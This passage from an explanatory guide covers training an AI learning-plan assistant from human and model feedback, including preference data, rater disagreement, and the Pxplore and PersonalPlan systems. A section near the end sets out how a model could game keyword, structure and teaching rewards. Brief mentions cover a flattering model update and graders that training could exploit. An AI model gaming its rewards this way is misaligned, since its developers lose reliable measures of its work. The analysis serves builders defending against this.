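A plain pairwise choice also doesn't record how strong the preference is. The LearnLM team's reviewers used a seven-point scale, from one tutor being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle. Without the middle option, raters who saw no difference would have to pick a tutor anyway.

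Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down takes almost no effort, but the learners who do it are not typical. Suppose 600 of 1,000 learners are satisfied and 2% of them click thumbs up, while 10% of the 400 dissatisfied learners click thumbs down. The builder receives 12 positive clicks and 40 negative ones, an approval rate of 23% when the true figure is 60%. Clicks can also make a model look better than it is, as with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew because the model had become too flattering.

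Each edit is more useful than other feedback records. If a tutor moves probability ahead of sampling distributions in a study plan, the edited plan can serve as an example answer for SFT, and the edited and original plans form a preference pair for DPO. A learner's own edits need more care. If she reduces her weekly study time from five hours to three, the change reflects her schedule and belongs in her user profile. If she deletes the hardest topic, the builder shouldn't assume that the shorter plan is better.

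Judging plans by whether learners finish them favours short and easy ones, though it sounds like the most objective measure. A learner might also stop early because she has already learned what she needed. To find out whether a type of plan helps people finish, the builder has to assign it at random among similar learners, and should also measure what they learned.

### How many comparisons are enough

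Suppose a builder wants to know whether working adults prefer plans with short daily sessions to plans with one long weekly session. If there is no real preference, about 50% will choose each. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute of veterinary epidemiology, uses a standard formula for the number of answers needed:

n = [ (z₁ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

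Here p₀ is 0.5, the proportion if there is no preference, and p₁ is the proportion the builder wants to detect, say 0.6. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a preference that doesn't exist to 5%, counting errors in both directions. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true 60% preference. The top of the fraction is 0.980 + 0.412, or 1.392. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 193.8, so the builder needs 194 comparisons. Detecting a 70% preference would take 47 comparisons, and detecting a 55% preference would take 783.

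If the statistics learner compared one pair of plans a week, she would need almost four years to give 194 answers, and her preferences would probably change in that time. The builder therefore has to pool answers from many users.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Ten answers each from 20 learners give less information than one answer each from 200, because a person who likes short sessions will tend to choose them every time. If the correlation between one learner's answers is 0.2, the effective number of answers is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71.

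Testing the wording of a question takes more people. If 50% choose the short sessions under one wording and 60% under another, the builder needs 389 answers in each group to detect the difference, according to *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge.

This calculation matters when the builder wants to draw a conclusion about one particular question. Each pair of plans in the training data doesn't need 194 judgements, because a reward model combines thousands of different pairs and can learn that people tend to prefer short sessions even if only one person judged each pair.

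Active selection means choosing questions whose answers are likely to improve the reward model most. If the model already predicts a 95% chance that people will prefer plan A to plan B, another comparison will probably confirm it. A 50% prediction could mean that the model has seen too few similar plans or that people are evenly divided, and more answers help much less in the second case. One way to distinguish these cases is to train several reward models on different samples of the data and ask about pairs on which they disagree.

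A question is worth asking an individual learner only if the answer would change her plan. Asking her favourite colour for the timetable, for example, would not reduce the risk of a wrong action. Liang and colleagues show, under idealised assumptions, that a question with m equally informative answers can reduce that risk to 1/m of its original level. Two well-chosen questions with three answers each could therefore reduce it to a ninth.

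### When raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human judgements on chatbot answers. In MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of answers, raters disagreed about which was better in 39% of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people judged each pair, they disagreed in 24% of 12,000. These counts leave out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

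Most of the disagreement didn't come from careless rating. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause and found that answer length contributed to 38% of the disputes in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Other disputes arose because the request was ambiguous or the answers assumed different levels of knowledge. Learning plans probably produce many disputes of these last two kinds, since "I want to learn statistics" could come from a nurse reading medical papers or a programmer changing jobs.

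Developers often keep only the majority's choice, so a three-to-two vote produces the same training record as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had disagreed about a pair of answers as when they had agreed. When most MultiPref raters had called two answers a tie, a model trained on majority votes still gave the answer it scored higher a 66% chance of being preferred, on average. Training on every individual vote lowered this to 58%, but the model still didn't reliably separate disputed pairs from agreed ones. Models that predicted a range of scores for each answer separated them better.

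*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that even methods designed for diverse raters can go wrong if they end up choosing one of several acceptable answers as the target. If some tutors would extend the plan and others would drop a topic, the assistant could offer the learner both options. To allow this, the builder has to keep each rater's answer, not just the winning one.

People sometimes rate the same thing inconsistently. In PRISM, a data set of rated chatbot conversations, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one rater had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 at different times. People probably have no stable preference about such a reply. When raters were inconsistent about more serious content, their scores often seemed to depend on which consideration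 came to mind.

Removing inconsistent raters to reduce noise may also shift the overall ratings. In the harm data, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

A cheaper precaution is to repeat a small share of the comparisons a few weeks later, with the order of the plans reversed. If a rater often changes their answer, the question may be unclear or the two plans too similar. The repeats also help catch drift, where a rater's standards change during a project.

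### Written feedback from an expert

When a tutor chooses between two plans, the choice records only which one they preferred. A comment can add the reason, for example that the rejected plan reaches regression before the learner understands standard errors. In the May 2026 preprint *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton tested whether such comments could reduce the number of expert judgements needed for training.

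A stronger language model stood in for the human expert. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.1 judged 1,000-word stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project. For each sample, the expert model wrote a critique and gave a score.

Having the expert score every sample would cost too much, so a weaker model graded them during GRPO training. The model in training could learn to satisfy this grader while the expert's opinion of its work fell. In one version, Ye and Benton used the critiques to write a rubric for the grader's prompt and had the expert score about 100 samples after every 50 training steps. If the expert's average score had fallen by one standard deviation or more since the last check, they stopped training, collected new critiques and rewrote the rubric. Otherwise they continued.

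In the other version, the researchers fine-tuned the grader on the critiques. These graders were harder to exploit, so the researchers updated them every few hundred steps without waiting for a decline.

As a benchmark, Ye and Benton trained directly on the expert's scores, using around 100,000 samples. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. Rubrics achieved up to 35% of that gain for stories with about 3,000 expert samples. They also achieved about 35% for experiment plans, but the grader had reached 39% there without any expert critiques, so the rubrics didn't help. Fine-tuned graders achieved about 80% of the gain for stories with up to 20 times fewer samples than the benchmark, and all of it for experiment plans with 10 times fewer.

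The best evidence that written comments help comes from a comparison on the stories. A grader trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, became unreliable within 200 steps of every update. A grader trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both.

This is still a lot of feedback for a small company. The smallest fine-tuning run for stories started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. If a tutor took ten minutes over each, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours. A rubric is more practical because each one drew on only ten samples, although the expert spent most of their effort checking for decline and choosing between rubrics. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Comments from several human tutors would also probably be less uniform than those from one model.

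They also tested active selection, choosing either the samples on which the grader's scores varied most or those on which its scores differed most from the expert's. Neither method produced a better grader prompt than choosing at random. They chose from only about 100 samples, so a larger pool might give a different result, but a builder could reasonably start with random selection.

### When a model can judge

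If a model can act as the expert in an experiment, a builder might wonder whether human raters are necessary. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of two groups of people on 209 pairs of answers, with one answer judged better than, the same as or worse than the other. GPT-4 agreed with extensively trained raters 64% of the time and with members of the public 44% of the time. The trained raters and GPT-4 may both have been more accurate, or the training may have taught those raters to value the same things as GPT-4. The questions covered general knowledge, logic and mathematics, not teaching.

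Evidence on using models to judge teaching is less encouraging. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which ratings from Prometheus2, a model built for judging, often correlated negatively with human ratings of tutors' replies. Newer models may be better judges, but that needs to be checked.

Models are more useful for writing bad examples. Petukhova and colleagues took 5,878 incorrect solutions to maths problems and had GPT-5 write a good tutor's reply to each. GPT-4.1 then wrote five worse versions of each reply, each with a different fault, such as a factual error or giving away the answer. This produced 29,390 preference pairs. Nobody had to judge which reply was better, because the researchers had requested the faults. When they inspected the pairs, the researchers found that many of the supposedly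 unclear replies only paraphrased the good ones, so they gave those pairs half weight in training. A builder could use the same method for faults that a simple rule can't produce, such as a scolding tone in a revised plan after the learner misses a week.

Before relying on a model's judgements, the builder can have the model and two tutors judge the same 200 pairs of plans, which measures agreement to within about 7 percentage points. If the model agrees with each tutor about as often as the tutors agree with each other, it can probably take over routine comparisons on that question, with tutors rechecking a sample. Where tutors often disagree, a single verdict from the model would hide the disagreement. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes judges trained to predict the whole distribution of human answers. If 60% of tutors would extend the plan and 40% would drop a topic, such a judge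 should give 60% for extending the plan.

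## Training an assistant that writes learning plans

Two systems show how a builder can use collected judgements to train a model to plan better. *Personalized Learning Path Planning through Goal-Driven Learner State Modeling* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Pxplore, which chooses a student's next lesson. *PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that plans how to teach one programming question to one person. Training for both systems starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and continues with group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

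The training signal for both systems came from experts, other language models and hand-written rules, not from learners' preferences. But like anyone who builds a planner, both teams had to express the quality of a plan as a number that software can compute thousands of times.

### What Pxplore records about a learner

A team at Tsinghua University built Pxplore for an existing online learning platform. Pxplore picks one lesson at a time instead of writing a whole plan in advance, and the sequence of picks becomes the student's path. The team cut 148 courses into short units to serve as lessons. Before each choice, a search finds the ten units that best match the student's profile, and the trained model can pick only from those ten.

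The model bases its choice on a learner state, a structured record of the student's long-term objectives, short-term objectives, explicit motivations and implicit motivations. Each entry has a description, a measure with a threshold, evidence, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a status of met or not met. In one example, after a student told the AI teacher to skip a page, a wish to control the course was added to the record as an implicit motivation with a confidence of 0.80. For the statistics learner, a short-term objective might be to explain what a sampling distribution is, with the question she asked in week four as evidence and a status of not met.

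GPT-4o wrote these records from the logs of 300 sessions, so every objective is a model's guess. In another example, the record lists grasping basic AI concepts as an objective, based on one question about Monte Carlo tree search. If a student asked such a question in passing, the record could list an objective she never had, and training would then reward lessons that meet it.

### From expert choices to a reward

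Pxplore's training uses human judgement at the SFT stage. Three experts identified the best next lesson for each learner state, and SFT raised the probability that the model gives their choice. If that probability is 10%, the loss for the example is −log(0.10), or 2.30, and at 70% it falls to 0.36. The team used 250 of the sessions for training and kept 50 for testing. If each session took ten minutes, the 250 training sessions would take each expert about 42 hours, which is a modest amount of work.

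In GRPO, the model tries out lessons that no expert has judged, so the team needed a reward that software could calculate for any of them:

reward = sum over entries of w × confidence × (met after − met before)

Here w is the weight of an entry, and "met" is 1 or 0. Suppose all weights are 1 and a lesson changes the statistics learner's short-term objective from not met to met, with a confidence of 0.75. The reward is 0.75. Another lesson on the same topic earns no reward because the objective was already met, which encourages the model to move on. A lesson that takes her most of the way to the threshold also earns no reward, although a tutor might consider it very useful.

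A language model evaluates whether an objective has been met. Lim and colleagues describe this evaluator as working from the student's interactions, but it is prompted to combine the old record with the content of the next lesson. It could hardly do otherwise in training, because the student never took most of the lessons being tried out. An objective therefore counts as met roughly when a model classifies the lesson as covering it, which is much weaker than evidence that the student learned it.

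### One GRPO step

Suppose the assistant writes four plans in response to the statistics learner's request for a revision, and their rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the plans' adjusted scores, called advantages, are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Training then adjusts the probability of every token in each plan. For a token with probability ratio q (its new probability divided by its old one) and advantage A, the model maximises

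min( q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

averaged over tokens and plans, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The clip function limits q to a narrow range. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, suppose an update would raise the probability of a token in the best plan from 0.10 to 0.13. The ratio is 1.3, but the formula counts it as 1.2, so the model gains nothing from pushing that token any further in this update. For the worst plan, it gains nothing from pushing a ratio below 0.8.

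The advantages depend only on the relative differences between rewards within the group. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 would give the same four advantages, so GRPO reinforces the best of four bad plans as strongly as the best of four good ones. If all four plans have the same reward, the advantages are all zero and only the KL penalty remains. Pxplore uses the same normalisation, but first adds to each lesson's reward the estimated change in the value of later lessons. Lim and colleagues intended this addition to produce planning beyond the next step.

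Every token in a plan also gets the same advantage. If the 0.8 plan has a sensible order of topics but an impossible week seven, this step makes both more likely. Over many groups, impossible weeks should appear more often in low-scoring plans, so training should make them rarer, but that takes a lot of samples.

In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to assign credit more precisely. Their method replays a response with and without the information a particular check uses, and measures how much the model's prediction changes at each token. The tokens where it changes most get most of that check's advantage. The method outperformed the comparison methods on database queries, instructions with several constraints, and calls to software tools. It also seems suited to a check on weekly hours, but they didn't test it on learning plans.

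### How much each stage added

To test Pxplore, Lim and colleagues had each model choose a lesson for the held-out sessions, then measured the share of learners' objectives and motivations that the evaluator marked as met. They call this share the alignment rate, a term unrelated to AI alignment.

| Model | Prompted | With the learner state | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7% | 52.5% | 62.7% | 65.5% |
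| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 51.9% | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 58.5% | not tuned | not tuned |

For Qwen3-8B, supplying the learner state added about 13 points, and SFT added about 10. If the entries are independent observations, those gains are 3.1 and 2.5 times their standard errors, so they are probably real.

The gain from GRPO is much less certain. After SFT, Qwen3-8B met 178 of 284 entries, and after GRPO it met 182 of 278. The difference is 2.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.0, which is compatible with anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 11. The entries also come from only 50 sessions, so they aren't fully independent. Comparing the two models session by session might give a more precise estimate. Llama also improved, by 3.5 points, but that gain is within sampling error too.

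The total number of entries differs between models because the evaluator can add new ones after each lesson. This difference accounts for about half of the apparent gain from GRPO. If the total had stayed at 284, the 182 met entries would have given a rate of 64.1% instead of 65.5%. GRPO was supposed to improve long-term planning, but the number of long-term objectives met stayed at 39. This is disappointing, though a test of one lesson at a time couldn't have shown much about long-term planning.

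Lim and colleagues also report reward totals, but these repeat the counts of entries met and are not separate evidence of success. For Qwen3-8B, the total is 178.0 after SFT and 182.0 after GRPO, the same as the number of entries met. The totals match the counts for every other model too, except GPT-4o without the learner state (145.8 against 146). If the totals had included confidence scores like the 0.65 and 0.75 in the paper's own examples, they should have been clearly lower.

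GPT-4o with the learner state reached 58.5%, 7 points below the tuned Qwen3-8B. That gap is 1.7 standard errors, so the small model was probably better at this task, but the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o also dates from 2024.

Another test compared Pxplore with GPT-4o using experts' judgements, which are a better standard than the evaluator that supplied the reward. Three experts labelled each candidate lesson best, acceptable or unsuitable, and Pxplore's first choice was the lesson they labelled best more often than GPT-4o's was. This is good evidence that Pxplore learned to choose as experts do, but the test didn't include the model after SFT alone, so it doesn't show which training stage was responsible.

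A builder with a limited budget could reasonably stop after SFT. A good learner record and a few hundred expert choices produced about 23 of the 26 points that Qwen3-8B gained.

### Pxplore's trial with students

Lim and colleagues randomly assigned 22 undergraduates to Pxplore or a system that recommended the next lesson by matching content. Everyone took a test, studied the same 30-minute lesson on artificial general intelligence, spent 15 minutes on the lesson their system chose, and took a second test. The Pxplore group's average score rose from 61.8% to 90.1%, and the comparison group's rose by less.

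But the two groups finished with similar scores. The Pxplore group gained more because it started lower, which can easily happen when 22 people are split at random into two groups. Students with low scores also have more room to improve. Since the assignment was random, comparing the final scores is fairly natural, and they show no clear benefit.

The rise of 28 points doesn't measure learning very well either. The second test had different questions, including two short answers that made up 20% of the score, so it may have been easier or harder. Most of the study time went to the lesson that both groups shared. Pxplore also rewrites lessons to suit each learner, so even a clear advantage for its students might have come from the rewriting and not from the choice of lesson.

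Students rated Pxplore 0.36 points higher for relevance and 0.18 points higher for personalisation on a five-point scale. With 11 students in each group, these differences total only four points and two points, so a few students could account for them.

The trial shows that the system can run on a live platform and that students were happy with it, rating their satisfaction 4.64 out of 5. To show that it teaches better, the team would need far more students. With 11 in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which would be an enormous effect for one 15-minute lesson.

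### PersonalPlan: learning from a larger model's plans

PersonalPlan needed no experts to write or choose its training examples. Wen and colleagues took questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another. The site links duplicate questions, so the same problem often comes with the profiles of several people who asked about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a question, the profile of the person asking and a good answer, then wrote a plan for teaching that person to solve the problem. The resulting data set has 3,043 plans for 1,730 groups of questions.

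Each plan lists a few AI tutors with different roles, the subtasks, the steps within each subtask, and the steps that have to come first. An average plan has about three tutors, four subtasks and ten steps. A plan covers a single tutoring session, but its structure would also suit a twelve-week course, with topics in place of subtasks.

Software rejected plans with missing steps or circular prerequisites. A language model then scored the rest from 1 to 5 on five criteria and kept only those that scored at least 4 on each and at least 22 in total. Two people later checked a sample of 200 of the remaining plans and agreed that 88.5% were adapted to the learner in structure and not just in wording. That is encouraging, but nobody tested whether real people learned from the plans, so SFT trains the model to reproduce Claude's version of good teaching.

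Wen and colleagues trained two LoRA adapters on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The outline adapter selects tutors and subtasks based on the question and profile. The steps adapter then adds steps, tools and prerequisites to the outline. For the statistics learner, the outline would be the list of topics, and the steps would be the readings and exercises for each week.

During SFT, the steps adapter is trained on Claude's outlines, but in use it works from the outline adapter's, which are often worse. The team therefore added an alignment stage. The outline adapter writes two outlines, and a rule selects the one closer to Claude's. A DPO loss makes the outline adapter more likely to produce the selected outline. The steps adapter is then trained on that adapter's outlines, which are what it will receive in use.

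Neither adapter produced working plans by itself, which is unsurprising because each produces only half a plan. This result doesn't show that two adapters work better than one trained on whole plans.

### Three rewards and a penalty

In the GRPO stage, three rules score each complete plan from 0 to 1.

- The structure reward is the average of three checks: whether the prerequisites are free of circles, what share of them refer to steps that exist, and whether the tutors have the tools they need.
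- The profile reward is the share of keywords from the learner's profile that appear in the plan. If five of eight appear, the reward is 0.625.
- The teaching reward is the share of four phases that the plan includes: finding out what the learner already knows, demonstrating the idea, having her apply it and checking the result. Software detects most phases from words in the steps. The opening phase counts only if the step also asks for the learner's input.

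PersonalPlan normalises each reward within the group before combining them. Suppose a builder checks whether four plans fit into five hours a week and whether their topics are in a workable order. Plans A and B pass only the hours check, plan C passes only the order check and plan D passes both. Adding the scores first gives totals of 1, 1, 1 and 2, so A, B and C all get an advantage of −0.58. Normalising each check's scores first gives A and B −0.42 and C −0.73. Plan C does worse because it failed a check that the other three plans passed. *GDPO* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA, reports that normalising separately consistently beat ordinary GRPO in its experiments with several rewards.

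A plan also loses 10 points if software can't read it, if its prerequisites form a circle or if it uses an invalid tool. No combination of the other rewards can offset this penalty. The penalty also changes the advantages of the other plans. Suppose the combined rewards are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the last plan has circular prerequisites. Its score falls to −8.66, and the advantages become about 0.32, 0.57, 0.82 and −1.71. The weakest valid plan now has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely.

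Wen and colleagues originally gave the same penalty to plans that never asked the learner for input. They dropped it after finding that in some groups every plan failed the check. Subtracting the group mean then canceled the penalty, so training did not favor plans that would have passed. They moved the requirement into the teaching reward, which can give a plan partial credit.

### What PersonalPlan achieved

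On 305 test cases with new questions, GPT-5.4 judged how well each plan fitted the learner's skills, goal and background. The larger PersonalPlan model scored 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.53 for GPT-5.4's own plans. The larger model's teaching score was 0.65, compared with 0.62 for GPT-5.4. A quarter of the teaching score comes from covering the four phases, which the training rewarded directly.

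GRPO seems to have helped more here than in Pxplore. One of its clearest effects was on tool use, where the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.55 to 0.69. However, Wen and colleagues explain that differences in this score mostly reflect the share of steps that use any tool, so the model may have learned to attach tools to more steps, which isn't necessarily better teaching.

The team also had GPT-4o carry out the plans with GPT-4o mini playing the learner. A judge found that the simulated learner had understood the answer in 92% of cases when the larger PersonalPlan model wrote the plan and 90% when GPT-5.4 did. The difference is too small to mean much, and GPT-4o mini may have been able to answer many of the questions before the lesson. When three models compared whole tutoring sessions from the learner's point of view, they preferred those planned by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.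 A small tuned model can evidently write well-structured plans, but the results don't show that its plans lead to better teaching than those of a strong model with a prompt.

### How a plan could game its rewards

Neither team reports that its model deliberately exploited the rewards, but the formulas have many gaps that a model could exploit. Anyone who copies the formulas should know where those gaps are.

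The profile reward is the easiest to exploit because it searches all the text in the plan, including the tutor descriptions. One sentence such as "This tutor has taught nurses who use Excel, R and SQL" could match every keyword without changing the lessons. The search also ignores word boundaries, so the keyword "R", for the programming language, would match almost any English sentence. A good plan may not need every keyword. Claude's plans mentioned 43% of a learner's listed skills on average, so training a model to raise this share could make it add irrelevant ones.

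The KL penalty wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the starting model adds such a sentence to one plan in a hundred, and the tuned model adds it to every plan. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log(100), or about 0.46. If the sentence raises the profile reward from 0.43 to 1, the gain of 0.57 exceeds the penalty.

PersonalPlan probably did more than repeat keywords, since the structure of its plans also changed when the researchers swapped the profile. Still, it would be safer to reward plans for meeting the learner's needs in ways software can check, such as leaving out topics she has mastered and fitting into the hours she has. These checks matter because *PersonaPath* (2026), a benchmark with synthetic learners, found that current models still struggle to adapt a learning path to what a learner knows.

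A less obvious gap in the structure reward is that a plan gets a perfect score if it lists no prerequisites and mentions no tools. Without prerequisites, the plan can't contain a circle, and the formula gives it full marks for references to existing steps. Such a plan for the statistics learner could list topics in any order, with regression before averages. Teachers can fix this by writing the prerequisites once for the whole subject, so that every plan is checked against their list instead of its own.

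A plan can get the full teaching reward with four short steps that contain the right words, even if the demonstration is poor. The phases can also come in any order. Wen and colleagues allowed this because only 16.6% of Claude's plans followed the standard order, and good teaching can start with an attempt at the problem. But the rule doesn't distinguish a deliberate opening exercise from a test on something the learner has never seen. None of the three rewards penalises a plan that simply gives the learner the answer. Tutors could read a sample of the highest-scoring plans every few hundred training steps and look for empty phases.

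In Pxplore, the model could favour lessons that mention many objectives briefly, because the evaluator judges from the lesson's content. It could also get credit for objectives that weren't listed before the lesson, because the evaluator may add entries that the lesson suggests, and the formula counts a new entry as progress if it is already marked as met. For example, a lesson on the history of statistics could get credit for satisfying an interest in history that the student never showed. A builder can prevent this by setting the list of objectives before the lesson and ignoring later additions. A short quiz after the lesson would better test whether the student met the objectives, although it can only help to train later versions of the model.

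### Adding learners' comparisons with DPO

The alignment stage in PersonalPlan would be a convenient place to add learners' preferences, because it already uses pairs of outlines and a DPO loss. Suppose Claude's outline for the statistics learner has four topics, and outlines A and B also have four each. A shares three topics with Claude's outline, and B shares two. The rule divides the number of shared topics by the number of distinct topics across the two lists, which gives 3/5 for A and 2/6 for B. It does the same for the tutors and averages the two results. If A and B have the same tutors, A is the preferred outline.

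Suppose the learner reads both outlines and says she would be more likely to finish B, because it introduces data from her job sooner. The builder records B as the preferred answer and A as the rejected one. The loss function stays the same, but training now raises the probability of B relative to A. The outline adapter can learn from this without anyone writing a rule about data from work.

Outlines are also easier to judge than complete plans. A learner can compare two lists of topics and weekly hours in a minute or two, but she is unlikely to read two twelve-week plans closely. Software should discard any outline that exceeds her hours or breaks the teachers' prerequisites before she sees it. Both options will then include required topics such as probability, so her choice can't teach the model to skip them. After the outline adapter changes, the steps adapter needs more training on the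 new outlines, as in the original system.

The order of DPO and GRPO matters. If GRPO comes second, its KL penalty should use the DPO model as the reference. Otherwise the penalty will pull the planner back towards its behaviour before it was trained on learners' preferences. Even with the right reference, the rule-based rewards could weaken what the planner learned from DPO, since no rule measures whether a plan appeals to learners. Running DPO last avoids this, but it may bring back invalid plans, so the builder has to repeat the structural checks afterwards.

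With several thousand comparisons, the builder could instead train a reward model on them and use its score as a fourth reward in GRPO. Normalising that score separately would keep the other three rewards from outweighing it. Most builders will have less data at first, so it would make sense to start with DPO and add pairs judged by tutors, recording who made each choice.

Each record should also include the learner's profile as part of the request. The model can then learn that people with two free hours a week tend to choose short sessions, while people preparing for an exam choose mock tests.

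## Adapting one assistant to different users

Two people with the same job and the same free hours may want different plans. Even when each preference record includes the learner's profile, pooled data can't be used to tell which of them is asking. To serve both, the assistant needs information about each person beyond the profile and a way to use it.

### Why one reward model fails a divided public

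Suppose a reward model scores plans on two features, the share of time spent on practice and the weekly hours divided by ten. Plan A is 70% practice and takes eight hours a week, so its features are (0.7, 0.8). Plan B is 30% practice and takes three hours a week, so its features are (0.3, 0.3). Each user's score for a plan is a weighted sum of its features.

User 1 likes practice and only slightly minds long hours, so her weights are (2, −1). She scores plan A at 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6 and plan B at 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she prefers A with probability sigmoid(0.3), or 57%. User 2 has little time, so his weights are (0.5, −3). He scores A at −2.05 and B at −0.75, so he prefers B with probability sigmoid(1.3), or 79%.

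The average of their weights is (1.25, −2), which gives scores of −0.725 for A and −0.225 for B. A single model with these weights predicts a 62% probability that each user will prefer B, so User 1 gets the plan she likes less.

Training on pooled choices gives nearly the same result. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that a flexible enough standard reward model predicts the share of raters who chose each answer. With equal numbers of choices from users 1 and 2, that share is 61% for B. The paper also proves that the error is larger for a minority than for the majority, and that it grows as the majority grows. If nine learners in ten resemble user 2, the model predicts a 25% chance of preferring A, which is 4 points away from the majority's true figure of 21% but 32 points from user 1's 57%.

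The example also shows the limits of personalisation. User 1 is nearly undecided, so even a model using her exact weights would predict her choice correctly only 57% of the time, against 43% for the shared model. For user 2, both models would be correct 79% of the time. Using both users' exact weights would therefore raise average accuracy from 61% to 68%. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call this gap the room for personalisation. The gap is large only if people disagree with one another and each person is fairly consistent.

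### Profiles and notes that the model reads

The simplest method is to put a written profile in the prompt, so that the model samples its answer from π(y | x, profile) instead of π(y | x). *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how real people respond. The study went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM data set two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was Meta's ordinary Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and another had the person's profile in its prompt. The other two were tuned versions of the ordinary model, one with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings and one that also learned a vector for each person.

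The profile made the model less popular with participants. They picked the profiled model's first answer 17.7% of the time and the ordinary model's 22.0%. After whole conversations, they rated the profiled model 3.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. Much of this was due to length, since its first answers averaged 262 characters and the ordinary model's averaged 306. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the profiled model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant.

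The content of the profile seems to have mattered too. Profiles with only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment, led to an average rating of 52. Profiles that added GPT-4o's summary of the person's past conversations and ratings led to 59, about the same as the ordinary model. Age and gender are poor guides to how someone wants a chatbot to talk. A learner's free hours and prior knowledge directly affect which plan will work, so a profile with them should be more useful, but PRISM-X didn't test this. It also used models from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of a profile.

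A builder might instead put the learner's past choices in the prompt and let the model infer her taste. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models given such lists use the information about which answer the user chose. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the examples described a user with the opposite taste. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The examples did help the models, but apparently through cues such as the subjects of earlier questions. The models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better, but the same test would be easy to run on it.

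Written notes can also change as the assistant is used. The system that Liang and colleagues built starts with an empty memory. After each answer or correction from the user, it searches for the most similar existing note. If the match is close enough, a language model rewrites that note, and otherwise the system adds a new one. Under idealised assumptions, the expected number of mistakes over T requests is of the order of

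K + γ · T / m^k

Here K is the number of times the user's preferences change, and γ is the share of requests that are ambiguous. The assistant asks k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question has m equally informative answers. Suppose a learner asks for 52 weekly revisions, a quarter of them ambiguous, and changes her mind twice. If the assistant asks one question with three possible answers about each ambiguous request, the formula gives 2 + 13/3, or about 6.

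Besides the household test, this system was tested on online shopping, with simulated users who rejected any product that had a single unacceptable feature. After one learning period, the full system chose correctly 41.3% of the time, compared with 27.8% for an assistant without a memory. After the users' preferences changed and the system learned again, it chose correctly 70.3% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the assistant without a memory.

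Notes need to include when they apply. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a user likes Coke but wants tea when she is sleepy. A learner might have five hours a week to study, except in the month when her firm closes its accounts. If the note includes only "five hours", the assistant will be wrong that month and will have no reason to ask.

### Learning a user's taste from comparisons

People can't always describe what they like, even when they choose consistently. Personalised RLHF, or P-RLHF, is the method that Li and colleagues propose for learning it from their choices. The model stores a vector e_i for each user i and reads it before the request, as if it were a few extra tokens. Training adjusts these vectors together with the model's weights. In the simplest version,

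e_i = e_0 + o_i

where e_0 is a generic vector that all users share and o_i is the personal part. With many users, it is more efficient to learn a small shared set of vectors, V, and give each user only a list of weights, so that e_i = V · w_i.

The loss extends DPO. If m(i) is the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss, calculated with user i's vector, then

loss = −α · log sigmoid(m(i)) − (1 − α) · log sigmoid(m(0))

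The first term fits the individual user. The second trains the generic vector on the same choice, and the model uses that vector for anyone it has no data on. When α is 0.5, the two terms have equal weight.

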